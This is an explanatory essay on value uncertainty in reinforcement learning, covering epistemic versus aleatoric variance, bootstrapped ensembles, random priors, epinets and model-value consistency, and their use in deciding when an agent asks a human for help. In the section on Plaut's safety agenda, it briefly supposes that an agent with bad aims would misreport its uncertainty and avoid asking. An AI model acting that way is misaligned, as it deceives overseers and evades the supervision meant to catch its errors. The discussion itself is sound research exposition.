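# Value uncertainty as a sign of missing knowledge, and how planning should respond to it

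## The question and the background it needs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. Most agents keep value estimates, which are learned predictions of how much reward will follow from a situation or from a particular action in it. An agent can also estimate how far off those predictions might be, and this is called its value uncertainty. Researchers use value uncertainty to steer exploration, to make plans more careful and to decide when a machine should hand control to a person. The last use relies on the assumption that uncertainty is high where the agent lacks knowledge it needs, which is true in some settings and false in others.

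Suppose a delivery robot has carried parcels around one office building for months, then comes to a door it has never seen on the shortest path to its destination. Its software uses an ensemble of five value networks, trained on the same deliveries but started from different random weights. For the action "go through", the networks output 12, 11, 13, −6 and 5. For "take the long corridor", they all output something close to 5. The average for the door is 7, so a robot that chooses the action with the highest average goes through. Behind the door there may be a lobby or a stairwell, and rolling into a stairwell would end the wheeled robot's deliveries for the week.

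The spread of those five numbers could mean that the robot doesn't know what is behind the door. It could also be an accident of the random starting weights, in which case five estimates that happened to agree on 7 would have been based on just as little information. The robot can go through, take the corridor, stop and look through the glass panel, or call the porter. Any of these could be right, depending not only on the spread but at least also on how bad the stairwell is and how valuable the porter's time is.

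### States, rewards and values

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, presents the standard formal setting. At each time step, the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. One step later, it receives a reward r and enters a new state s′. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each possible pair of new state and reward, and it describes the environment completely. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

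The reward is a single number, and it is the designer's way of specifying what the agent should achieve. One robot in the chapter collects empty cans. It earns 1 for each can and −3 whenever it runs its battery flat and somebody has to rescue it. What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

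Here γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps from now is worth about 0.39 times as much as the same reward on the next step. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

A policy is a rule that assigns each action a probability in each state. Given a policy, the value of a state, v(s), is the expected return from that state onward. The value of an action, q(s, a), usually called a Q-value, is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The robot's numbers for the door and the corridor are estimates of Q-values.

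Values at neighbouring states constrain one another. The value of a state must equal the average, over the actions the policy might take and the outcomes that might follow, of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

v(s) = average of [ r + γv(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation. The chapter's example is a five-by-five grid on which an agent moves at random with γ = 0.9. The centre square has a value of 0.7, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4. Moves out of the centre earn no reward, so the centre's value should be 0.9 times the neighbours' average of 0.75, which is 0.675 and rounds to 0.7.

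An agent rarely has the function p, so it has to learn values from experience. It could wait until a run ends, see what the return was, and nudge its estimate toward that. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a later chapter of the same book, describes the quicker method that gives the chapter its name, in which the agent learns from its own next estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The bracket is the temporal-difference error, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. In the chapter's example, a driver leaves the office for home, expecting a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later, the driver reaches the car, sees that it is raining, and expects to need another 35 minutes. The error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes, so with α = ½ the estimate for "leaving the office" rises to 35. The learner can make this update before the car moves, without waiting to find out that the trip takes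 43 minutes.

The drawback of this speed is that errors spread backwards along with values. The robot's estimate for going through the door depends on its estimate for being on the other side, which no experience has ever corrected. There are too many states to store a value for each, so the agent uses a network with far fewer parameters than there are states. The network outputs a value for every state, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the accuracy of that value depends heavily on how the network generalizes.

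### Planning, and situations outside the training data

Some agents also plan, which requires a model, meaning anything that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. They can learn the model from the same experience as the values. In tree search, the planner uses the model to simulate the available actions, then the actions available after each of those, and so on. It scores the ends of the branches with value estimates and passes the scores back up the tree to choose the first action. Missing knowledge can cause errors in both the model and the value estimates. For example, the model may predict a lobby where there is a stairwell, and the value estimate for a stairwell may be wrong.

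Both kinds of mistake become more likely under distribution shift, when the situations an agent meets differ from those it trained on. The new door is a mild case. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026) describes worse ones, including neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and performed less well on X-rays from other hospitals, and a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk.

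Plaut, a researcher at UC Berkeley, builds a research agenda for AI safety on such cases. He starts by arguing that developers presumably would not have released a system that did bad things in training, so if it does bad things after release, the likely cause is some difference between training and deployment. He grants as exceptions that a fault may have existed in training but been too rare to find, that the developers may have found it and thought it acceptable, and that harm can come from several agents that are each safe alone.

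More varied training before release helps with the problem, but nobody can cover every situation a general-purpose agent will meet, and the world keeps changing after training ends. Better generalization is also limited, because the training data sometimes don't determine the right answer. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients, and is then deployed where the counter also holds a vase. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are consistent with the robot's experience, so a better learner with the same data couldn't tell which was right either. Constant human supervision might catch the mistake, but it requires many attentive people, who may still react too slowly to check each action before it happens. A second AI system acting as supervisor can also misgeneralize.

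The remaining option is supervision on request, in which the agent recognizes that it is in an unfamiliar situation, asks for help, and does something safe until help arrives, which may mean doing nothing. Plaut therefore separates the question of how to detect distribution shift or uncertainty from the question of how to behave after detecting it. He treats uncertainty as a useful proxy for distribution shift, especially when outsiders can't measure the shift because a company keeps its training data private.

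The vase example shows how that proxy can fail. The robot should be uncertain about the vase, but whether its value estimates actually spread depends on how its software generalizes. Five networks with no vases in their training data could easily all rate the fastest arm movement as the best, even though it goes straight through the vase.

Plaut accepts that an agent with bad aims would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends the approach as part of training, where designing the agent to be unsure of its true objective gives it a reason to ask. He does not offer it as a way to catch agents that are already misaligned.

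### The argument from value uncertainty

Value uncertainty is an attractive candidate for the detector in this scheme, because the agent already computes values and needs no separate alarm. The case for relying on it has four premises:

1. Missing knowledge makes value estimates uncertain.
2. The agent can compute that uncertainty.
3. The size of the uncertainty tracks the size of the error, and low uncertainty means that there is no important gap.
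4. There is a response to high uncertainty that does better than ignoring it.

If all four hold, an agent that watches its value uncertainty will act safely where it is ignorant.

The link between missing knowledge and uncertain values is clearest in *MINT* (Fang, Imani and Lan, 2026), a method by which a planning agent asks a human yes-or-no questions. The paper defines a knowledge gap as an unknown that affects what happens next or what reward follows, and represents it as a set of possible environments. Each environment has its own best achievable Q-values, and the variance of those values across the set measures how much the gap matters. If a door is equally likely to lead to a lobby worth 12 or a stairwell worth −6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 9. With this setup, uncertain values indicate missing knowledge almost by definition. But somebody has to supply the set, and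 if every environment in it has the lobby behind the door, the variance is zero even if the door actually leads to the stairwell. Fang and colleagues trained their network on examples in which they had deliberately masked known facts, and the agent starts asking questions only after it has detected a gap, such as an object it cannot identify with confidence.

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of whether an agent can compute the uncertainty when nobody has listed the possibilities. It built on an older result that epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data, is roughly inversely proportional to how densely the training data cover an input. A value network's uncertainty should therefore be higher in unfamiliar states, and a threshold on it could trigger a handover to a human supervisor.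 The agent moved on a 12-by-4 grid with a wall between the halves. In training, it started on the left and had to reach a target on the right. For the test, the researchers swapped the start and target sides.

One set of networks had ten output heads, each trained on its own random share of the data. The heads' disagreement shrank during training but stayed higher in the swapped task throughout, so a threshold would have separated the two tasks. Another set estimated uncertainty with dropout, which means switching neurons off at random and measuring how much the output varies. During training, this uncertainty sometimes rose, and the gap between the familiar and the unfamiliar task reversed. The outcome therefore depended on the method even in a toy problem, and swapping the two halves of its world is a much cruder change than adding one vase.

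*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states the reasoning formally. With a suitable method, training reduces uncertainty for the state-action pairs in the training data, so pairs outside the data will have higher uncertainty. That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a network uses the same weights for all its inputs. An update that narrows the spread at one door can also narrow it at others, including doors the robot has never opened.

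The pattern often appears in practice. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) reports that, after 100 million steps of play in video games with computer-generated levels, an agent's value predictions disagreed little on the levels it had trained on and more on new ones.

However, the argument works only if the uncertainty tracks mistakes, not just unfamiliarity. A freshly painted door may be unfamiliar to the robot but harmless. If builders took up the floor last night behind a door the robot has used a thousand times, going through it is dangerous, but nothing in the robot's past data would make its estimates spread. The second half of premise 3 is therefore the riskiest part of the argument, and working systems depend on it. When the variance falls below a preset threshold, the agent in *MINT* treats the unknown object as having little effect on the plan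 and continues without asking a question.

The remaining premise concerns how an agent responds to a gap in its knowledge. *When to ASK* (2026) describes an agent that consults a language model whenever its uncertainty passes a threshold, on the grounds that high epistemic uncertainty indicates too little experience with similar observations. It computes that uncertainty with dropout, the technique that did badly on the grid. But an agent can detect a gap and still handle it poorly, and ordinary scores rarely show whether the detection or the response failed. Of the 64 benchmarks surveyed in *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), ten are for agents that combine vision, language and physical action. None of the ten separately scores the agent's predictions of consequences, and only two explicitly test whether the agent can judge its own success.

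Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether language-model agents notice when they lack essential facts. They removed or blurred several such facts in each of a set of programming and database tasks, and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated human questions. Given all the facts, four leading models of the time solved 75 to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When the models had to judge when to ask, they solved 4 to 24%. In some failures, the model was confident in a wrong belief and showed no sign of detecting that it was missing information. In others, it detected a great deal of uncertainty but still got the task wrong.

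## Three different things that "variance of the value" can mean

An engineer who sees in a log that the variance of the value was high at the new door could interpret this in at least three ways. The robot may have too little data to estimate the door's value, in which case a few trips would provide enough. Outcomes at the door may vary from run to run, however well the robot knows it. Or the outcome may depend on a specific fact that the robot can't observe, in which case someone should ask the porter about it.

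Two papers on "value distributions" may be measuring different things. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that agents should learn the whole distribution of the return, which they called the "value distribution", and not just its mean. But the value is the mean return, so in a known environment it is a single number. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) explains that "return distribution" is the better name because returns vary by chance in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty), whereas a range of possible values comes from the agent's limited data (epistemic uncertainty). Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use "value distribution" literally, for the range of values that are plausible when the agent doesn't fully know its environment.

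### The law of total variance

Let M be a full description of how the environment behaves. Many such descriptions may fit the agent's data, each with some probability. Under any one of them the return G can still vary from run to run, because the environment and the policy may both involve chance. Averaging over that chance gives one number, the value under M, and a different M may give a different value. The law of total variance is a standard identity that adds up the two kinds of variation:

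Var(G) = Var_M( E[G | M] ) + E_M[ Var(G | M) ]

E[G | M] is the value if M is right, so Var_M(E[G | M]) is the variance of the value across plausible environments. The squared spread of an ensemble is an attempt to estimate it. Var(G | M) is the return variance if M is right, and E_M averages it over the plausible environments. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applies the identity to neural networks, with the network's weights in place of M. It treats the variance of the mean prediction as epistemic and the average remaining variance as aleatoric.

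A robot faces a door that opens on an unknown fraction q of attempts, with a reward of 10 when it opens and 0 when it doesn't. The robot knows nothing about q, so it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The door's value is 10q, and its variance over the possible values of q is about 8.3. The variance of the return for a fixed q, averaged over those same values, is about 16.7. After 98 attempts, 49 of which open the door, the variance of the value falls to about 0.25 and the average return variance rises to about 24.75, so the total is still 25. An agent that monitored only this total would not detect that it had learned anything, because the next attempt is as hard to predict as the first was, even though the robot now has a much better estimate of q.

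This identity has no separate place for a fact that is already settled when the agent acts but that the agent can't observe. The networks of Depeweg and colleagues receive an extra random input that stands for such unobserved features, and its whole effect goes into the aleatoric term. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does the same for agents that face many variants of a task, and describes not knowing which variant the agent is in as a large source of aleatoric uncertainty. Applying the law a second time, with H for the hidden fact, separates it from pure chance:

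Var(G) = Var_M( E[G | M] ) + E_M[ Var_H( E[G | M, H] ) ] + E[ Var(G | M, H) ]

The middle term measures how much the expected return depends on the hidden fact. The last term measures the randomness in the return that would remain even if the agent knew both the environment and the fact.

### Three doors

Passing a door pays 10 if it is open and 0 if it is locked. In each of these cases the robot thinks the chances are even:

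- Case A: the door is either always open or always locked, and the robot has never tried it.
- Case B: a caretaker tosses a coin before each run and opens or locks the door accordingly. The robot has made thousands of runs but can never see the lock.
- Case C: an electronic lock tosses a fair coin at the moment the robot pushes.

| Case | Variance of the value across the ensemble | Return variance | What removes the uncertainty |
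|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed door, never tried | 25 | 0 | One attempt |
| B: door reset before each run | 0 | 25 | A question to someone who can see the lock, asked anew each run |
| C: coin toss on contact | 0 | 25 | Nothing |

In case A, half of an ideal ensemble outputs 10 and half outputs 0. The mean is 5 and every member is 5 away from it, so the variance is 25. In cases B and C, every member has learned from experience that the average is 5, so they all output 5. That is the correct value, but their agreement doesn't help predict the next run. The same happens when ensemble members output choices instead of values. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, every well-trained member chooses heads, so the ensemble is unanimous even though the toss is nearly even.

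Cases B and C give the robot exactly the same stream of observations and rewards, so every statistic it computes from that stream, including the spread and the return variance, is the same in both. But in case B the porter can see the lock. Suppose the corridor gives a reward of 4. Without asking, the robot should take the door, which is worth 5 on average. If it can ask without losing any reward in case B, it takes the door when it is open and the corridor otherwise, which averages 7, so the question is worth 2 on every run. In case C, the porter knows no more than the robot, so the question is worth nothing. To act well in both cases, an agent therefore needs a model of what it could find out, and from whom, as well as its uncertainty estimates.

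The table also assumes that in case A the members differ in the way the possibilities do. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that they may not. If networks train on many buildings, half of which have this door open, the best single prediction for a new building is an even chance. With enough training, every member converges on that prediction and the disagreement vanishes, even though nobody has tried the door in the new building. Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks on a problem of the same form, where the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats (a unit of information) throughout. The ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. For such an ensemble, case A has the same statistics as cases B and C.

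### What counts as reducible

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) bases the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty on the modeller rather than the world. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric otherwise. By this standard, the uncertainty in case B is aleatoric for a robot with no telephone and epistemic for one that can phone the porter.

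Even in case C, whether uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric depends on what the robot can measure. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict it better than chance, so the aleatoric uncertainty would become epistemic. This hardly matters for a delivery robot, which will never have the instruments, but it matters more on the road. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) classify uncertainty about traffic hidden behind a blind corner as aleatoric, since no amount of driving experience would reveal the traffic. However, a camera on the opposite corner would reveal it.

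The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty can move during a conversation. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) discusses a chatbot that receives a vague question. Its uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible given only the words so far, but reducible if it can ask what the user meant. Once it decides to stop asking, the remaining uncertainty is irreducible again.

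Young makes the dependence exact. People usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and measure it by mutual information, which is how much the agent would learn about the outcome from knowing the hidden fact. Young constructs a case in which this definition and this measure conflict. All the training data come from one place, where the labels are coin flips, and the question is about another place, where the label equals a hidden bit. The mutual information is one full bit, so by the usual measure all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Yet no amount of data from the training place would reduce it, though a single observation from the other place would remove it.

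A robot that always takes the corridor is in this position with the door in case A. Pushing the door once would remove its uncertainty, which another thousand corridor trips would not reduce at all. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more data of the same kind would reduce from uncertainty that only a different source of data would reduce, and keeps "aleatoric" for what is left once the hidden fact is known. Within a single run, case B is uncertainty of the second kind, although its standard label is aleatoric. A system that responds to every high epistemic reading by collecting more of its usual data could continue forever without reducing the uncertainty.

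Researchers disagree even about how much epistemic uncertainty case A contains. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to its minimum if it means how many models remain. Disagreement is the more useful definition for a robot choosing a route, since two possibilities that differ by 10 points can matter more than a hundred that differ by a tenth of a point.

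### Estimating the two parts

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the split that many later agents use. Each of their networks outputs a set of quantiles of the return. The 10% quantile, for example, is the number that the return falls below in a tenth of runs. Write yᵢⱼ for quantile j according to network i. Then:

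epistemic = average over j of [ variance over i of yᵢⱼ ]

aleatoric = variance over j of [ average over i of yᵢⱼ ]

The epistemic and aleatoric parts add up to the total variance of all the yᵢⱼ. Suppose there are two networks and two quantiles. In case A, one network outputs (10, 10) and the other outputs (0, 0), so the epistemic part is 25 and the aleatoric part is 0. In cases B and C, both networks output (0, 10), so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 25.

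These formulas are close to the law of total variance but not the same. Suppose one network predicts a certain 5 and the other predicts an even chance of 0 or 10. Both put the value at 5, so the variance of the value is zero, and the average return variance is 12.5. The quantile formulas split this 12.5 into 6.25 epistemic and 6.25 aleatoric, because the networks disagree about the shape of the distribution. A cautious agent should care about that disagreement, but it isn't uncertainty about the value. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* presents the sum of the two parts as the variance of the Q-value across plausible networks. The sum can't equal that variance in general, because the variance is never larger than the epistemic part alone. The error doesn't harm the paper's agent, which explores using only the epistemic part and reached almost three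 times the median score of a comparable agent without it on Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels.

Clements and colleagues use two networks to estimate both parts. Half the mean squared difference between the networks' quantiles estimates the epistemic part, and the covariance of their quantiles estimates the aleatoric part. They prove that the variance of one network's quantiles is a biased estimate of the aleatoric part, because errors in the individual quantiles add to the variance. With two networks, independent errors cancel out of the covariance on average.

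One test of the difference used a small grid with a cliff. The path along the edge had an average return of 4.8, with a 5% chance that wind would blow the agent off, and the safe path always returned 4. Two agents each subtracted a multiple of its aleatoric estimate from each action's value, and both learned to take the safe path. The agent with the biased estimate took longer to find that path and fell more often while learning.

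The corrected version still has other biases. In temporal-difference learning, the networks train towards a target that includes the agent's own next estimate. Their disagreement therefore measures "one-step" uncertainty about that target, as Clements and colleagues acknowledge, and not uncertainty about the whole return. If the target contains a bad guess about the far side of the door, the networks can agree on that guess. *Uncertainty Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Luis Goncalves, 2025) cites a related theoretical result, which shows that agents learning this way without a model of the environment end up with a distribution over update rules rather than over values.

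Ensemble members can also agree because they started out alike or learn alike. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) address this in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, a method for choosing which past experiences an agent should learn from again. They add a term equal to the squared distance between the ensemble's average and the training target. If all the members say 5 and the target is 10, this term is 25 even though the disagreement is zero. But the term is also 25 for the coin toss in case C, because its outcomes are always 5 away from the average, even when the ensemble has learned that average perfectly. They divide by the aleatoric estimate, which makes noise count for less but does not remove it. Their agent still did better on a standard set of 57 Atari games than the usual method, which favours experiences with large temporal-difference errors.

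*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies an ensemble of this kind to running an electricity grid and adds a training penalty that directly pushes the members' average returns apart. This prevents a collapse, but the size of the spread then depends partly on the penalty strength the designer chose.

Two estimates computed with separate formulas can also carry nearly the same information. Kirchhof and colleagues report a comparison of many methods in which the epistemic and aleatoric estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so inputs that scored high on one nearly always scored high on the other. The comparison covered predictors such as image classifiers, not agents, and the methods split entropy instead of variance. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an agent's two estimates reliably measure two different kinds of ignorance.

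### Gaps that do not affect value

All of these quantities measure how much ignorance affects the return, not whether the ignorance exists. The robot may not know the colour of the carpet behind the door, who works there or what the building was used for in 1950. If none of this changes any reward, the value is the same under every possibility and its variance is zero.

An identity in Young's paper shows the same thing for observations. How much an observation reduces uncertainty about a target equals how much it reveals about the hidden fact, minus how much it would still reveal to someone who already knew the target. A photograph of the carpet reveals its colour, but it would reveal just as much to someone who already knew the robot's return. The difference is therefore zero, and the photograph doesn't help predict the return.

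It also matters which value the agent examines. Suppose exactly one of two doors is open and the robot doesn't know which. A robot that knew would earn 10 in either case, so the best achievable value of the state has no variance. The Q-value of each door, however, is either 10 or 0, with a variance of 25. A robot that checked only the variance of the state's value would miss that it needs to learn which door is open. Checking Q-values can cause the opposite error, which is to flag uncertainty that doesn't affect the choice. If the office might pay a bonus of 10 for the delivery whichever route the robot takes, every Q-value has a variance of 25, but the best route is the same with or without the bonus.

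Value variance is often useful because it ignores gaps in knowledge that are irrelevant to the task. A robot that called the porter about every unfamiliar carpet would soon annoy the porter. An alternative is to count visits to each state and treat rarely visited states as uncertain, but Carrasco-Davis and colleagues object that such counts ignore the task. Fang and colleagues' question-asking agent uses value variance so that it asks only about gaps that could change the outcome.

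The merit depends on the agent having the right goal. If the learned goal of Plaut's coffee robot gives breakage no weight, then sweeping the vase aside has the same value in every plausible environment, and the variance is zero. Yet the owner would say that the most important thing the robot doesn't know is whether the vase matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly criticizes Conservative Q-Learning, a method that lowers the values of actions missing from the training data, for dealing with epistemic uncertainty without modeling ambiguity about what people want.

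M can include the goal as well as the environment, so the variance can also reflect uncertainty about the goal. Luis and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward function, but note that their theory extends easily to unknown rewards. If breaking the vase might be worth −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, the value of the arm movement that breaks it has a variance of about 67, enough to trigger almost any sensible alarm. Ordinary training doesn't produce this variance, because every member of the ensemble learns from the same reward signal and misses whatever that signal leaves out.

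## How an agent computes its uncertainty about values

In case A, the ideal ensemble split evenly over the untried door. Training does not make real networks split this way, because none of their training data come from that door. A designer therefore has to add a source of disagreement that training removes only where there are data. The disagreement also has to reach earlier states, because a robot choosing a route two corridors away needs to take into account that one route leads to something unfamiliar.

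### Bootstrapped ensembles

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) uses the bootstrap, a method from statistics. To find out how far off an estimate might be, a statistician draws many new data sets from the original one, with replacement, and computes the estimate on each. An estimate that depends on a few observations varies a lot across the new sets, because some of them leave those observations out.

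The agent is a version of DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen image. One shared body processes the image, and K small output heads each produce their own Q-values. For each episode (one complete run of the task), a random mask determines which heads learn from it. The agent picks one head at random when the episode starts and follows it to the end. This approximates Thompson sampling, a rule that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. Keeping the same head throughout lets the agent carry out a plan of many steps towards something that only that head rates highly.

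The heads should disagree away from the data because they start from different random weights and no training example there pushes them toward the same estimate. Resampling doesn't help at the new door, because no trip went through it, and leaving out trips only changes what a head learns about the old doors. On Atari the masks made so little difference that the final version gave every head all the data. The heads still differed because they had different starting weights and each learned from its own estimates of the next state's value, which can turn small differences into large ones. Osband and colleagues found this sufficient in their experiments but warned that it "will not work in all situations".

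On 49 Atari games, the agent with ten heads reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, and its peak scores were roughly the same. That was a good result in 2016, but it measures exploration, not whether the spread of the heads' value estimates was close to the error in those estimates.

### Fixed random priors

Suppose the robot has never earned a reward on any trip. Every head can then fit the data perfectly by outputting 0 for everything, including the new door, and the spread disappears. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by adding a fixed random function p to each trainable network f:

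Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + pₖ(s, a)

Each pₖ is a network with random weights that never change, and training adjusts fₖ until their sum fits the data. Suppose a familiar door is worth 5, and the two priors output 3 and −2 there. The trainable networks learn 2 and 7, so both sums are 5. At the new door the priors might output −4 and 6, and the trainable networks haven't been trained to cancel that difference. The method assumes that they won't cancel it by accident when they generalize from the familiar doors.

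The spread across members is exactly right when the value is a linear function of the inputs and both the noise and the agent's initial beliefs are Gaussian, provided that each member trains on targets with fresh noise added. Each member is then a sample from the correct Bayesian posterior. For example, if a single unknown value has an initial variance of 4, and one trip measures it with a noise variance of 1, Bayes' rule gives a posterior variance of 1/(1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Each member's estimate is 0.8 times its noisy copy of the measurement plus 0.2 times its random prior, so the variance across members is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4, which is also 0.8.

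The variance would be 0.8 whether the trip had earned 12 or −6, because in the linear Gaussian setting it depends on how much data there is and where it was collected, not on the measured values.

The same paper explains why dropout, which did badly in the grid test by Sedlmeier and colleagues, is a poor substitute. Duplicating every item in the training data changes neither the best dropout network nor the variation in its output, so an agent that relies on dropout can't distinguish one visit to a door from a thousand identical visits.

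Osband and colleagues tested the priors on an N-by-N grid in which the agent drops one row at each step. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it moves right every time. Random exploration needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes to find that reward. Ensembles of 20 networks with fixed priors solved grids up to size 60, with a learning time that grew roughly as N³. Without the priors, ensembles did not scale to the large grids, even with their weights pulled towards the random starting values. In a second task, the agent had to swing up a pole and balance it, and only the version with priors earned a positive total reward.

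### One network with a random index

An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as one network. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general design in which the network takes a random index z as a second input. The agent keeps the input x fixed, draws several values of z, and measures how much the output f(x, z) varies. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) expresses an ordinary ensemble of K networks in this form by drawing z uniformly from the integers 1 to K and using network z to produce the output.

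The index lets a network distinguish case A, where the door is permanently open or permanently locked, from case C, where a coin toss on contact decides. In both cases, a conventional network gives a single push an even chance of opening the door. The cases differ only in the joint prediction for two pushes. In case C, all four combinations have a probability of ¼. In case A, "open, open" and "locked, locked" each have a probability of ½, and mixed results are impossible. A network with an index can represent case A by predicting "open" for half the values of z and "locked" for the rest. Osband and colleagues prove that a network can make nearly perfect single predictions in a decision problem and still lead to choices no better than random guessing, whereas sufficiently accurate joint predictions lead to nearly optimal choices.

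"Epistemic Neural Networks" also proposes a version that needs little computation, called the epinet, which is a small network attached to a large one. The epinet takes z and some of the large network's internal features as inputs, and its output is added to the large network's output. It has a trainable part and a fixed random prior, so the spread should be large away from the data for the same reason as before. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an image classifier with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, with fewer parameters than two of those classifiers.

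This saving requires the extra assumption that the large network encodes new things differently from familiar ones. If the epinet receives only the features in the large network's last layer, and that network encodes a new door almost exactly like an old one, the new door gets the old one's low spread.

### Disagreement between a value and its own forecast

*Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* measures an agent's uncertainty about a state's value as the standard deviation of several estimates of that value. Many planning agents can already produce these estimates because they have a value network and a learned model. The first estimate comes directly from the value network. For the second, the agent simulates one step with the model and adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted next state. Simulating more steps in the same way gives further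 estimates.

For example, the robot's value network outputs 5 for the hallway in front of the new door. The model predicts that one step gives no reward and leads to a state for which the network outputs 8, so the second estimate is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. It predicts that a second step also gives no reward and leads to a state for which the network outputs 10, so the third estimate is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The standard deviation of 5, 7.2 and 8.1 is about 1.3.

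The true values and the true model satisfy the Bellman equation, so an agent that had both would get equal estimates from simulations of any length. If the estimates differ by more than the chance variation from sampling simulated steps, the model or the value network must be wrong somewhere. In familiar regions, training on real experience makes the model and the value network more consistent with each other. Elsewhere they can be inconsistent, and the estimates then differ because a long simulation relies more on the model and a short one more on the value network.

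But the estimates can agree and both be wrong. If the model predicts a lobby where there is a stairwell, and the value network gives a high value to the hallway in front of it, the estimates may match perfectly. Training on real data rules out many such mistakes, but the agent has no real data from behind the new door.

In a five-by-five grid, the researchers removed every move into one corner from the training data. The inconsistency was higher in unvisited states than in visited ones, and after 20 simulated steps its pattern resembled that of an explicit ensemble. In five video games, training on more levels reduced the inconsistency on unseen levels and improved scores there. The researchers also used the inconsistency to guide exploration by a simulated walking robot, after removing the smaller rewards from its task. In the hardest version, an agent that added the inconsistency to its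 value estimates scored 330 out of a possible 1,000. The same agent with an ensemble of value networks scored 280, a difference well within the variation across three runs. The basic agent scored 80.

### Carrying uncertainty back through time

A spread in the values at the door is of little use to a robot at the junction two corridors earlier unless it also appears in the values there. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer criticize a family of methods that lose this uncertainty in a single step, even if the estimate at the second state is perfect. In their example, one state always leads to another, with no reward and no discounting. The two values are equal, so they must be equally uncertain. But suppose the agent treats the first value as a separate random quantity and trains it to minimize the expected squared distance from the second. Any variance in the first value adds to that distance,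 so the best solution has no variance.

The correct rule follows from the Bellman equation. In any one plausible environment in which the action has a fixed result, the value is V(s) = R + γV(s′), where R is the expected reward. The agent knows neither R nor V(s′) exactly. If its uncertainty about one is independent of its uncertainty about the other, the variances add, and multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ²:

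Var V(s) = Var R + γ² Var V(s′)

With a discount of 0.9, a local variance of 4 three steps away contributes 0.9⁶ × 4, or about 2.1. The standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 0.9³, from 2 to about 1.46, just as a reward three steps away would.

When the next state can vary, the rule averages over the possible next states, using the agent's mean estimate of their probabilities:

U(s) = local variance at s + γ² × average of U(s′)

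O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017) named this the uncertainty Bellman equation in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*. The local variance covers what the agent doesn't know about the immediate reward and where the action leads. Since the equation has the same form as the one for values, with variance in place of reward, the agent can learn U by temporal-difference learning, using a second output on the same network.

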